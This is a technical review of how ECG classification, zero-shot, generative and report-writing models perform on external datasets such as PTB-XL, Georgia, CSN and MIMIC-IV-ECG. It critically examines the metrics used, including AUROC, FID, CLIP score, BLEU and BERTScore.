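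For sinus bradycardia, the model is probably right more often than its PTB-XL score suggests, because annotators seem to have often left a slow heart rate uncoded. The model flagged 15.3% of the PTB-XL recordings that lack the label, but only 1.9% of such recordings in a collection from Georgia in the United States. If all the flagged PTB-XL recordings did show sinus bradycardia, about 18% of the dataset would have the condition instead of the labelled 2.9%. In the Georgia collection, 16% of recordings have the label.

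The infarction row compares two different labels. The Shanghai label means an acute infarction with ST elevation, a particular change in the trace. PTB-XL's codes don't separate acute from old infarctions, and Yu and colleagues counted all 5,288 recordings with an infarction code as positive. A model that looks for emergencies should not flag old infarctions, so a sensitivity of 2.5% is weak evidence of how it would handle a real emergency. The DeepECG models' scores for infarction and ischaemia also fell by about 0.12 on the public datasets, but the two results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

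Several other conditions did badly on PTB-XL:

| Condition | Cases in PTB-XL | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior fascicular block (a partial left-sided conduction block) | 1,623 | 0.908 | 20% |
| Prolonged QT interval (slow electrical recovery) | 117 | 0.878 | 15% |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened main pumping chamber) | 2,354 | 0.842 | 44% |
| Right ventricular hypertrophy | 126 | 0.833 | 10% |
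| Non-specific intraventricular conduction delay | 787 | 0.768 | 12% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles) | 179 | 0.761 | 5% |

PTB-XL has too few recordings of some conditions to show how well the model detects them. For example, the model detected complete AV block in 10 of the 16 recordings that have it, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 86% for its sensitivity.

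Results for a condition can also differ a lot between outside datasets. The model's sensitivity for ventricular premature beats was 95% on PTB-XL and 46% in the Georgia collection. On Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo (CSN), the model found only 14% of atrial flutter cases, and it flagged fibrillation in about 10% of the recordings without a fibrillation label. CSN has 8,046 recordings labelled as flutter and 1,780 labelled as fibrillation, whereas fibrillation is several times as common as flutter in the Shanghai, PTB-XL and Georgia data. Many of CSN's flutter labels are probably really fibrillation, in which case labelling errors lower the model's scores.

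One of the ultrasound tests comes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital behind MIMIC-IV-ECG. The model had to detect from the ECG whether the heart pumps out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber per beat. Sensitivity was 68% at the original hospital, 50% at another Shanghai hospital and 44% in Boston. PPV was about 64% at the original hospital (calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and frequency of the condition), 69% at the second and 76% in Boston. Judged by PPV alone, the model would seem to have improved, although it missed a larger share of the patients with the condition.

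### Zero-shot classification

The models above can only report the conditions in their label lists. Zero-shot models can score any condition that someone can describe in words, and nobody trains them on the labels of the target dataset. They work as follows:

1. Researchers train an ECG encoder and a text encoder together on recordings and their reports. The two encoders produce embeddings of the same length.
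2. A tester writes a short text for each condition in the new dataset, and the text encoder turns it into an embedding.
3. The ECG encoder does the same for each new recording.
4. The similarity between the two embeddings is the recording's score for that condition. The tester computes AUROC from these scores and the dataset's labels.

D-BETA, the model by Pham and colleagues, learned from 779,891 Boston recordings and their machine reports. For a batch of $B$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the embedding of recording $i$ and $t_j$ that of report $j$. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they do not. One part of the training minimises

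$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{ij}\,x_i^{\top}t_j}}$$

One part of the training raises the product $x_i^{\top}t_j$ for matching pairs of recordings and reports and lowers it for all others. The model also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the recording and the report, and to judge whether a recording and a report match.

For that matching task, the researchers must supply wrong reports. Boston's reports repeat the same wording, so a report chosen at random as the wrong one for a normal recording will often be correct. Pham and colleagues instead draw the wrong report from the 64 whose embeddings are furthest from that of the right one. This raised the average zero-shot AUROC from 0.706 to 0.725 in tests that used only the names of the conditions as text.

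Their main baseline, MERL, is an earlier model that also aligns recordings with reports but has no reconstruction step. The two models' zero-shot AUROCs were:

| Dataset and labels | MERL | D-BETA |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, broad diagnostic groups | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| PTB-XL, finer diagnostic groups | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| PTB-XL, waveform shape | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| PTB-XL, rhythm | 0.785 | 0.886 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.828 | 0.801 |
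| CSN | 0.744 | 0.763 |

D-BETA scores about 0.02 higher than MERL on average, mostly because of rhythm labels on PTB-XL, but MERL scores higher on CPSC2018. Both models' averages are far below the 0.95 to 0.99 that supervised models reach for common conditions, although they include many harder labels.

The wording of the descriptions affects the scores more than the choice between the two models. For the scores in the table, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each condition's name into a fuller description. With the bare names, and the same recordings, labels and weights, D-BETA's average fell from 0.771 to 0.725 and MERL's fell from 0.753 to about 0.62.

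Zero-shot models have an advantage over classifiers trained on a small outside dataset. Pham and colleagues list results for ten ECG encoders trained without report text, each with a final classification layer trained on labelled recordings. The encoders scored between 0.71 and 0.81 on PTB-XL's broad groups when that layer was trained on PTB-XL, but only between 0.56 and 0.62 on the groups shared by PTB-XL and CPSC2018 when it was trained on CPSC2018. D-BETA scored 0.77 on the shared groups without training on any labelled recordings.

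The most striking zero-shot result is D-BETA's AUROC of 0.968 on the small Brazilian CODE test set. A supervised model trained on Brazilian data scored 0.966, and the doctors in training and medical students scored between 0.905 and 0.936. The comparison with people is unfair because a person who answers yes or no has only one threshold, which makes their AUROC just the average of sensitivity and specificity. The test set also covers only six fairly distinct abnormalities.

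*From Token to Rhythm* (Wang, Xu and Yu, 2025) introduces MELP, a model trained on 745,447 Boston recordings at three scales. It learns to generate the report from short stretches of signal, match groups of heartbeats with single sentences, and match the whole recording with the whole report. Its text encoder is trained beforehand on cardiology articles and the Boston reports. The zero-shot test uses only the embeddings of the whole recording and the whole text. Wang and colleagues report that MELP gets better zero-shot results than earlier models.

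*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZETA, which keeps D-BETA frozen but replaces the single text description of each condition with findings for and against it. For sinus bradycardia, "hr <60bpm" is a positive finding and "hr >60bpm" is a negative one. Three language models generated the findings, and a doctor specialising in cardiology corrected them. ZETA compares the recording with every finding and combines the similarities into one score. Its main attraction is that doctors can check the reasoning by seeing which findings contributed. Tang and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive with earlier methods.

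None of these tests measures how well a model works with German. The testers wrote their descriptions in English and used PTB-XL's recordings and codes but not its reports. The tests do show that a model can be sensitive to English wording, so German could plausibly cause problems too.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a hospital needs one for each condition to use a zero-shot model for diagnosis. It cannot choose these thresholds sensibly without some labelled recordings.

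### Agreement between the studies

The Brazilian and Shanghai studies share six conditions on PTB-XL, and their AUROCs agree well:

| Condition on PTB-XL | Brazil, image model | Brazil, signal model | Shanghai, CardioLoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
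| Sinus bradycardia | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.948 |
| First-degree AV block | 0.946 | 0.862 | 0.962 |

All three models perform worst on bradycardia and first-degree block. Both diagnoses depend on a measurement crossing a limit, which is the heart rate for bradycardia and the delay between atria and ventricles for first-degree block. Annotators may reasonably ignore a value just past the limit, but this can't fully explain the poor performance, since sinus tachycardia also depends on a limit and all three models perform well on it.

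First-degree block is about equally common in the Shanghai test set (3.5%) and PTB-XL (3.6%), so frequency cannot explain why CardioLoom's AUPRC for it fell from 0.879 on the Shanghai set to 0.497 on PTB-XL. About 44% of its positive predictions on PTB-XL were correct, close to the 46% for the Brazilian image model. Such similar error rates in two models from different continents suggest that the cause lies at least partly in PTB-XL, most likely in its labels.

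Sensitivity differed more between the studies. For atrial fibrillation on PTB-XL, the Brazilian image model had a sensitivity of 90% and CardioLoom 60%. Different cut-offs could explain this, particularly if the Brazilian team chose new ones for PTB-XL. For right bundle branch block, the figures were 94% and 60%, but the two teams counted different cases. Yu and colleagues included incomplete blocks, which gave a frequency of 7.6%. The sensitivity, specificity and PPV that Sangha and colleagues report imply a frequency of about 2.6%, so they probably counted only complete blocks.

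The two newer studies' results differ most for enlarged chambers. The DeepECG models kept an AUROC above 0.92 for this group, while CardioLoom scored between 0.83 and 0.84 on PTB-XL for thickening of either ventricle and for enlargement of the left atrium. PTB-XL makes up only 6% of the public recordings in the DeepECG test, so a weakness specific to that dataset would barely lower the pooled score. CardioLoom also scored 0.950 for left ventricular hypertrophy on CSN, which again suggests that the lower scores are due to PTB-XL rather than the condition in general.

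## What happened when an ECG generator trained in Boston was tested on German data?

ECGTwin, a generator trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG from Boston, still produced fairly realistic signals when its developers ran it on the German dataset PTB-XL without fine-tuning. But the signals had less accurate heart rates than on the Boston data and matched the report text less closely. The developers suggested that the German reports caused the weaker match. They did not test this, and their results give it only mixed support. For DiffuSETS, an earlier generator from the same group, the match to the text declined less on PTB-XL.

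### What ECGTwin generates

ECGTwin simulates what a patient's ECG would look like under a different condition. The user supplies a real recording from the patient, called the reference, and describes the patient's condition at the time and the target condition. Each description consists of one or more report statements, a heart rate, an age and a sex. In one example from *ECGTwin*, the reference shows a 76-year-old woman's slow heartbeat of 58 beats per minute, and the target is atrial fibrillation at 67 beats per minute a year later.

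The developers trained the model on pairs of recordings from the same patient, using one as the reference and the other as the target. A patient with $n$ recordings supplies $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 744,372 Boston recordings gave 6.4 million pairs.

Training had two stages. In the first, the developers trained a network to turn the reference ECG into 256 numbers, called the base vector. The network learned to produce similar vectors for recordings from the same patient and different vectors for recordings from different patients, so the base vector should capture what stays constant in a person's ECG.

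They then trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an ECG:

1. A separate network compresses each recording from 12 × 1,024 values to 4 × 128. Call the result $z_0$.
2. During training, the developers mix $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$. The mixture at step $t$ is $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000, so later steps contain more noise.
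3. A noise predictor receives $z_t$, the step $t$, the base vector $b$ and the target condition $c$. Training minimises the squared error of its guess, $\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,b,c)\rVert^2$.
4. To generate an ECG, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and expands the result back into 12 leads.

The 1,024 values per lead correspond to 102.4 samples per second. At that rate a signal can represent frequencies only up to about 51 Hz, so the difference between PTB-XL's original sampling rate of 400 Hz and Boston's 500 Hz should no longer matter.

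### Two routes for the conditions

The noise predictor receives the target condition through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each report statement into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the model appends the heart rate, age and sex to each embedding. At every step, the noise predictor computes how much weight to give each statement for each part of the signal. When the developers generated an ECG with a ventricular premature beat, the statement naming that beat received the most weight where the misshapen beat appeared.

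The base vector and the step number enter the noise predictor by the other route, adaptive layer normalisation. A small network turns them into scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$. The noise predictor standardises its internal values, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and adds $\beta$. It also uses $\alpha$ to scale values directly. These factors apply to the whole signal, which suits general information about the patient.

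Each statement has its own embedding, so the model can in principle give little weight to a statement it cannot use. This matters on PTB-XL, where the developers supplied both German and English text for many recordings.

### The text encoder

ECGTwin's text encoder is nomic-embed-text-v1.5, a general-purpose model from Nomic AI. Nomic AI's download page, *nomic-embed-text-v1.5*, lists English as the model's only language. In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) also describe the previous version as an English model. They trained it on books and Wikipedia, then about 235 million pairs of related texts, and finally 1.6 million higher-quality examples.

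The encoder also splits text with a tokeniser designed for English, which tends to break German words into fragments. Nomic AI's instructions for version 1.5 use bert-base-uncased, the same tokeniser that Nussbaum and colleagues used.

German reports can still be of some use. Many cardiology terms have the same Latin and Greek roots in German and English, so the encoder may well place "sinusrhythmus" near "sinus rhythm". Ordinary German words are probably harder. If the encoder fails to represent "nicht auszuschliessen" (cannot be excluded) in a report about infarction, the generator could produce an ECG showing an infarction that the cardiologist only considered possible.

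A multilingual alternative already existed almost a year before the February 2026 revision of the ECGTwin paper. The software developer Willison (2025) described Nomic's multilingual successor in *Nomic Embed Text V2* in February 2025.

### How researchers score a generated ECG

There is no single correct output for an ECG generator, because two real recordings of the same patient with the same diagnosis also differ. *DiffuSETS* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a set of measures for evaluating generated ECGs, which ECGTwin reused.

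**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares generated and real ECGs as groups. A pretrained ECG network called Net1D turns each recording into a list of features. If the real features have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

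With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real ECGs, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the generated ones, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. A lower FID is better, but the scale depends on the feature network, so no particular value counts as good.

**Precision and recall** here measure how well generated recordings match real ones, not how well a model diagnoses. Each recording is a point in the feature space. Lai and colleagues draw a sphere around every real point, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one of these spheres. For recall, they draw the spheres around the generated points and count the share of real points inside. Low precision means that many generated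 signals look unlike any real one, and low recall means that the generator misses some of the variety in real signals.

**Heart-rate error** is the average absolute difference between the requested heart rate and that of the generated signal. It is the easiest measure to interpret because it doesn't use a feature network.

**CLIP score**, the measure of how well a signal matches its text, is the cosine of the angle between the scoring model's embeddings of the two, $R_{\text{signal}}$ and $R_{\text{text}}$:

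$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}\cdot R_{\text{signal}}}{\lVert R_{\text{text}}\rVert\,\lVert R_{\text{signal}}\rVert}$$

The maximum score is 1. Lai and colleagues built their scoring model from Net1D and a small network that projects a language model's text embedding into the same space. They describe the model as pretrained on real ECGs and text, but do not name the dataset. If they used Boston data, a lower score on PTB-XL could mean that the scoring model, rather than the generator, works less well on that dataset. *ECGTwin* does not specify which text encoder its own scoring model uses.

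### The results on PTB-XL

The developers compared ECGTwin with four other models. Two are ablations, versions of ECGTwin with one of the special routes removed. Both use a diffusion transformer (DiT) as the noise predictor. DiT-CA keeps cross-attention for the target condition and adds the base vector and step number to the noisy signal. DiT-adaLN joins all the report statements into one text and sends everything through adaptive layer normalisation. A variant of ECGTwin with a U-Net instead of a DiT had a lower FID in Boston (18), but the published PTB-XL results include only the DiT version.

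DiffuSETS-p is the group's earlier generator, modified to accept a reference recording. *Personalized Heart Disease Detection via ECG Digital Twin Generation* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAVQ, which also needs a second recording, from another patient who has the target disease. A text encoder uses the reports to help locate the segments that show disease, and the model combines the disease features of the second recording with the normal features of the first.

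Each cell below gives the result on held-out Boston data and then on PTB-XL:

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Heart-rate error (beats per minute) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGTwin | 26 → 41 | 0.872 → 0.743 | 0.896 → 0.949 | 7.03 → 10.23 | 0.789 → 0.729 |
| DiT-CA | 99 → 416 | 0.855 → 0.706 | 0.903 → 0.950 | 9.04 → 7.35 | 0.783 → 0.723 |
| DiT-adaLN | 51 → 199 | 0.873 → 0.686 | 0.893 → 0.948 | 7.73 → 6.88 | 0.752 → 0.708 |
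| DiffuSETS-p | 245 → 335 | 0.848 → 0.690 | 0.849 → 0.917 | 10.76 → 13.76 | 0.709 → 0.689 |
| LAVQ | 234 → 588 | 0.829 → 0.844 | 0.519 → 0.310 | 38.96 → 39.82 | 0.674 → 0.718 |

*ECGTwin* concludes that both routes are needed because the full model "maintains strong performance" on PTB-XL while the ablations degrade substantially. The FID results support this, but the other measures mostly do not. The full model's recall on PTB-XL is within 0.001 of the ablations', its CLIP score is only 0.006 above DiT-CA's, and its heart-rate error is the worst of the three.

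The five measures used on PTB-XL also don't check whether a generated ECG still resembles the particular patient's, which is what ECGTwin was designed to achieve. The developers did check this on Boston data and found that base vectors from real and generated ECGs clustered by patient, but they used only three patients. They also used only Boston data to show that generated ECGs can help train a classifier for an individual patient.

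### Realism and variety

ECGTwin's FID rose from 26 in Boston to 41 on PTB-XL, but the rise is uncertain. The developers repeated each test five times, with standard deviations of 2.8 in Boston and 13 on PTB-XL. A 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 31.

The amount of data may also have affected the FID. ECGTwin needs two recordings per patient, and most patients in PTB-XL have only one, so the dataset supplied 4,269 pairs, compared with 399,499 in the Boston test set. A smaller sample tends to raise FID even when the generator is perfect, because the estimated means and covariances are less accurate. For two samples of $n$ recordings from the same distribution, the expected squared distance between their means is $2\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$. This part of the error would be about 94 times as large with PTB-XL's number of pairs as with Boston's.

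It is unclear whether the developers used all the Boston pairs, though. At their reported speed, and with all 1,000 steps, one pass through the pairs would have taken more than three days on their graphics card, so they seem unlikely to have made five passes for each of several models. If they drew similar numbers of pairs from both datasets, sample size would explain little of the rise.

ECGTwin's FID on PTB-XL was 41, while the other models' FIDs ranged from 199 to 588. Sample size is very unlikely to explain such large differences. They are the study's best evidence that ECGTwin's design helps on unfamiliar data.

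Precision fell and recall rose for all the models except LAVQ. This may be because the generators were trained on hospital patients in Boston, who have a wider range of abnormalities than the patients in PTB-XL. A generator could then cover nearly everything in PTB-XL and still produce many signals unlike anything in it, so a fall in precision would partly reflect PTB-XL's narrower range.

The pairs are also an unusual selection from both datasets. PTB-XL has 2,930 more recordings than patients, so at most 2,930 patients (16%) can have contributed a pair. One patient in the Boston test set has 168 recordings, which make 14,028 pairs, or 3.5% of the total. People with repeated ECGs are probably sicker than average. Nobody has published the language mix of these patients' PTB-XL reports.

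### Heart rate

On PTB-XL, ECGTwin's heart-rate error rose from 7.0 to 10.2 beats per minute, while the errors of both ablations fell. Its error there was about 49% larger than DiT-adaLN's. *ECGTwin* calls its deviation from the best method minor, but an error of ten beats can change a diagnosis. If a user requests sinus bradycardia at 55 beats per minute and the model produces 65, the generated ECG does not show bradycardia.

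The German text is unlikely to be the cause. The user enters the heart rate as a number, and DiT-CA receives that number and the reports through the same cross-attention route as ECGTwin. If German statements had interfered with that route, DiT-CA's error should also have risen, but it fell from 9.0 to 7.4.

The developers obtained the requested heart rates differently for the two datasets, but that doesn't explain the increase either. For the Boston data, they usually calculated the rates from the beat intervals stored with each recording. PTB-XL has no such field, so they measured the rates from the waveform, as they had to do for generated ECGs. The requested and generated rates should therefore be more consistent with each other on PTB-XL. That could help explain why the ablations improved, but it makes ECGTwin's larger error more puzzling.

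LAVQ's error of about 39 beats per minute on both datasets probably comes from its preprocessing. Hu and colleagues cut each recording to seven beats and stretched or compressed the segment to a fixed length. At 80 beats per minute and 500 samples per second, the segment lasts about 4.9 seconds. If software treats it as a ten-second recording, the heart rate appears to be 39. Segments from patients with heart rates of 60 or 100 would also appear to have a rate of about 40. If ECGTwin's developers kept this preprocessing, LAVQ could not have followed the requested heart rate on any dataset.

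### Did German reports lower the CLIP score?

ECGTwin's CLIP score was 0.060 lower on PTB-XL, the German dataset, than on the Boston data. The developers call the PTB-XL scores "slightly lower" and suggest that the text encoder "may not be fully optimized" for German. But the drop is larger than those caused by removing either of the two routes, which lowered the Boston score by 0.006 or 0.037. Even LAVQ, whose heart rates were badly wrong, scored 0.674 in Boston, so the useful range of scores is probably narrow.

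The explanation is plausible because the encoder is meant for English. But the score could drop because either the generator or the scoring model handles German poorly, and the two cases would produce different results.

LAVQ's score rose by 0.044, which suggests that the scoring model was not the main problem, since that would tend to lower every generator's score. A problem in the generators fits the result better, because LAVQ takes the shape of the disease from another ECG and depends less on text. That would still explain only why LAVQ's score did not fall, so something else must have raised it.

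LAVQ is a weak test case, however, because it is unclear which data the tested version was trained on. Hu and colleagues originally trained LAVQ on PTB-XL, and *ECGTwin* states only that the developers adapted it for evaluation on Boston data "to the extent possible". If the tested version had already been trained on PTB-XL, a higher score there would not be surprising. Its much worse FID and recall on PTB-XL suggest that it had not been, but they aren't conclusive.

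The language explanation is harder to judge because the developers added English text to the reports they gave the models. PTB-XL has one report per recording, and they added one to three English phrases describing the recording's diagnostic codes, so even when the report was German, half to three quarters of the statements were in English. The models could often have drawn the right diagnosis from those phrases alone. Adding them was probably a sensible way to get good results, but we can learn little from the test about how the models would perform at a hospital that has only German reports and no codes.

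The phrases themselves may also have lowered the score, because they are descriptions of standard codes and are worded differently from the Boston machine statements the generator was trained on. Other possible causes are unrelated to text. For example, the scoring model may handle recordings from unfamiliar machines poorly.

The developers could have checked their explanation, for instance by translating the reports and repeating the test, but they published no such comparison. They also didn't publish the CLIP scores of real PTB-XL recordings paired with the original reports, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.729 is far below what a perfect generator would get.

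### DiffuSETS on the same dataset

DiffuSETS generates an ECG from a report, a heart rate, an age and a sex, without a reference recording. Lai and colleagues trained it on 794,372 Boston recordings and ran it on PTB-XL without changing the model. PTB-XL has 21,799 samples, as their methods section states, but their results section lists 299,712, which is the number of patients in the Boston hospital database.

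They also tested versions without the patient details (heart rate, age and sex), without the compression step, and without either:

| Version | FID | Precision | Recall | Heart-rate error (beats per minute) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 23.6 → 27.6 | 0.947 → 0.821 | 0.847 → 0.861 | 4.15 → 6.73 | 0.812 → 0.795 |
| No patient details | 51.1 → 41.2 | 0.942 → 0.756 | 0.841 → 0.881 | 12.25 → 13.29 | 0.799 → 0.788 |
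| No compression | 48.9 → 32.5 | 0.894 → 0.734 | 0.661 → 0.598 | 7.04 → 9.53 | 0.840 → 0.830 |
| Neither | 93.8 → 77.5 | 0.893 → 0.670 | 0.614 → 0.536 | 13.29 → 13.52 | 0.811 → 0.776 |

The full model changed in the same directions as ECGTwin on all five measures. But the three reduced versions had a lower FID on PTB-XL than in Boston, even though their precision and heart-rate error got worse. A change in FID between two datasets is therefore a poor measure of how well a generator transfers, because the real recordings used for comparison also change.

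The CLIP score uses a model to rate how well a signal matches its text, but a signal can apparently score well without looking much like a real ECG. The version without compression had the highest CLIP score on both datasets, even though its FID, precision and recall were all worse than the full model's.

The full DiffuSETS model's CLIP score fell by 0.017, less than a third of ECGTwin's fall. This is surprising if German was the main problem, because Lai and colleagues do not mention adding English phrases to the PTB-XL reports. They only put each report into an English sentence beginning "The report of the ECG is that". The smaller fall may be due to DiffuSETS's text encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which probably handles German better than Nomic's English model. DiffuSETS-p, which presumably kept the OpenAI encoder, also had a small fall of 0.020 in the ECGTwin study.

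This pattern gives the language explanation some support, but the models differ in much more than their encoders. The two studies also tested different selections of PTB-XL recordings and may have used different scoring models. Lai and colleagues credit DiffuSETS's performance on PTB-XL to its language model and the wording of its input, but none of their reduced versions changes either of these, so that claim is also untested.

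The generator does use some information from the text. When no heart rate was requested, DiffuSETS produced ECGs with heart rates clustered around 55, 80 and 110 beats per minute, which fit reports of sinus bradycardia, normal sinus rhythm and sinus tachycardia.

Lai and colleagues also asked cardiologists to review generated ECGs, which avoids relying on a scoring model. They judged that 76 of 100 ECGs matched every statement in the corresponding reports. In a separate test with 50 real and 50 generated ECGs, two cardiologists were about as likely to call a real ECG artificial as a generated one. All these ECGs were based on Boston data, and neither study reports a similar review for PTB-XL.

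## How do report-writing models score against another hospital's reports?

A model trained to write ECG reports at one hospital can recognise many common findings in another hospital's recordings, but the usual text scores measure this poorly. They mostly measure shared wording, so a correct report can score badly when the second hospital phrases its reports differently, and one wrong word can make a report incorrect while barely lowering its score. Comparing the diagnoses in the generated report and the hospital's own is more informative, although it depends on extracting those diagnoses correctly.

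### Scoring a report by its wording

Suppose a hospital's reference report is "atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response right bundle branch block". One model writes "AF with fast ventricular rate, RBBB", which means the same thing. Another copies the reference but writes "left" instead of "right", which is a different diagnosis.

BLEU measures how many of the generated report's words and phrases also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 uses single words, and BLEU-4 combines sequences of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the generated report's $n$-word sequences that occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the generated report and $r$ that of the reference, then

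$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of reports that are shorter than the reference. In the wrong report, 9 of 10 words match, as do 7 of 9 two-word sequences, 5 of 8 three-word sequences and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, so BLEU-4 is 0.66. The correct report shares only the words "with" and "ventricular" with the reference. It has no matching two-word sequences, so its BLEU-4 is zero.

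ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the generated report and the reference, with gaps allowed. Its score combines the shares of the two texts that this series covers. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms, gives most weight to how much of the reference is matched, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered.

| Measure | Correct report, different wording | Wrong report, similar wording |
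|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The METEOR scores are based on the metric's original settings and the assumption that its synonym list pairs "fast" with "rapid". Without that pair, the correct report would score only 0.10.

BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. A language model turns each word into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other report and averages the similarities. A paraphrase can therefore score well. But "left" and "right" occur in nearly the same contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, so the wrong report would probably still score close to 1. The correct report's score would depend on whether the language model had learned what "RBBB" means.

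*ECG-Byte* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2024) shows a model making this kind of mistake. The correct answer was "incomplete right bundle branch block", but the model produced "incomplete left bundle branch block", which matches four of the five words.

The measures can also rank the same models in different orders. *CAMEL* (2026) compared four models on PTB-XL. MELP had the highest BLEU-4 and ROUGE scores but the lowest BERTScore, at 44 out of 100, while the others scored about 84. GEM had the lowest BLEU-1 but the highest score from a language model that graded the reports.

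In principle, BERTScore can also compare texts in different languages. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares English output with PTB-XL's reports both directly and after machine translation, and uses the mean of the two scores as its main result. That mean is hard to interpret because the direct score also depends on how well the embedding model handles German.

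### Tests between Boston and PTB-XL

In an early test between the two datasets, Wan, Liu and colleagues (*MEIT*, 2024) trained four open language models to write reports for Boston recordings, then ran them on PTB-XL without further training. They published the results only as a chart and described the scores as slightly lower than those of the same models trained on PTB-XL.

The combined score may be a poor measure of correctness. It averages BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr-D, which measures shared phrases and gives more weight to unusual ones. CIDEr-D has a much larger scale than the other three. When trained and tested on PTB-XL, LLaMA-1 scored 3.97 on CIDEr-D but between 0.43 and 0.68 on the others, so CIDEr-D would make up 70% of the model's total in a plain average.

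It is also unclear which language the PTB-XL references were in. A model trained to write English reports can't match many words of a German one, so a slight fall in score suggests that the researchers used English translations. But the only text preprocessing they describe is removing empty values, sentences of numbers and very short reports.

Scores differ between the two datasets even when a model is trained and tested on the same one. The LLaMA-2 version of MEIT had a BLEU-4 of 0.581 on Boston data and 0.439 on PTB-XL when trained and tested this way. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to PTB-XL's smaller training set, but Boston's repetitive machine statements are probably also easier to predict word for word. A fairer way to measure how much a model's score falls on another dataset is to compare it, on the same test data, with a model trained on that dataset.

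The *ECG-Byte* results allow this comparison in both directions. ECG-Byte converts voltages into letters, merges common letter sequences into tokens, and feeds them to a small language model. Han and colleagues tested it on ECG-QA, a collection of questions and short answers that other researchers had built from both datasets with ChatGPT's help. The scores are out of 100:

| Test questions | Training questions | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
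|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | PTB-XL | 13.9 | 47.1 | 29.2 | 92.5 |
| PTB-XL | Boston | 8.7 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 91.5 |
| Boston | Boston | 11.2 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 91.3 |
| Boston | PTB-XL | 7.9 | 35.0 | 21.5 | 90.3 |

Training on the other dataset lowered BLEU-4 by 38% on PTB-XL and 30% on the Boston data, but BERTScore by only about one point. The four comparison models had similar scores when tested on the dataset they weren't trained on. Across all five models, including ECG-Byte, BLEU-4 ranged from 8.7 to 11.7 after training on the Boston data and testing on PTB-XL, and from 5.1 to 7.9 in the other direction. BERTScore stayed between 86 and 92, apart from one result of 78.

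A BERTScore of 90 and a BLEU-4 of 9 are not percentages of correct answers. Even a wrong answer usually has words similar to those in the reference, which raises its BERTScore. Many of the correct answers are just "yes" or "none", which contain no four-word sequence, so BLEU-4 depends on how the software treats missing sequences.

This may partly explain why *ECG-aBcDe* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher BLEU-4 across datasets on the same kind of questions. Its score is 30.8, which the paper describes as 3.9 times the best baseline, though its ROUGE-L and METEOR scores are only competitive with earlier work. Since 30.8 is about 3.9 times the 7.9 that Han and colleagues published, Xia and colleagues probably copied that baseline instead of recomputing it, and the two teams may have calculated BLEU differently.

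The ECG-QA tests do not show how well a model handles another hospital's report style, because the questions and answers in both datasets are in similar, generated English. The test from PTB-XL to Boston is also not fully external, because Han and colleagues had pretrained the comparison models' ECG encoders on the full Boston dataset and built ECG-Byte's tokeniser from 200,000 Boston recordings.

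### ECG-LENS and rewritten reports

In *ECG-LENS*, Das, Ahon and colleagues (2026) trained a report-writing model on PTB-XL and tested it on Boston data. They first had GPT-5.5 reduce each PTB-XL report to its main findings and translate it into standard English phrases, and a cardiologist reviewed the results. The model processes each lead separately and all 12 together. It also receives a short paragraph of likely diagnoses from MERL, the zero-shot classifier that was D-BETA's main baseline. They kept MERL frozen.

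ECG-LENS scored almost as well on the Boston data as on PTB-XL:

| Measure | PTB-XL | MIMIC-IV-ECG |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.651 | 0.628 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.569 | 0.562 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.501 | 0.472 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.729 | 0.634 |
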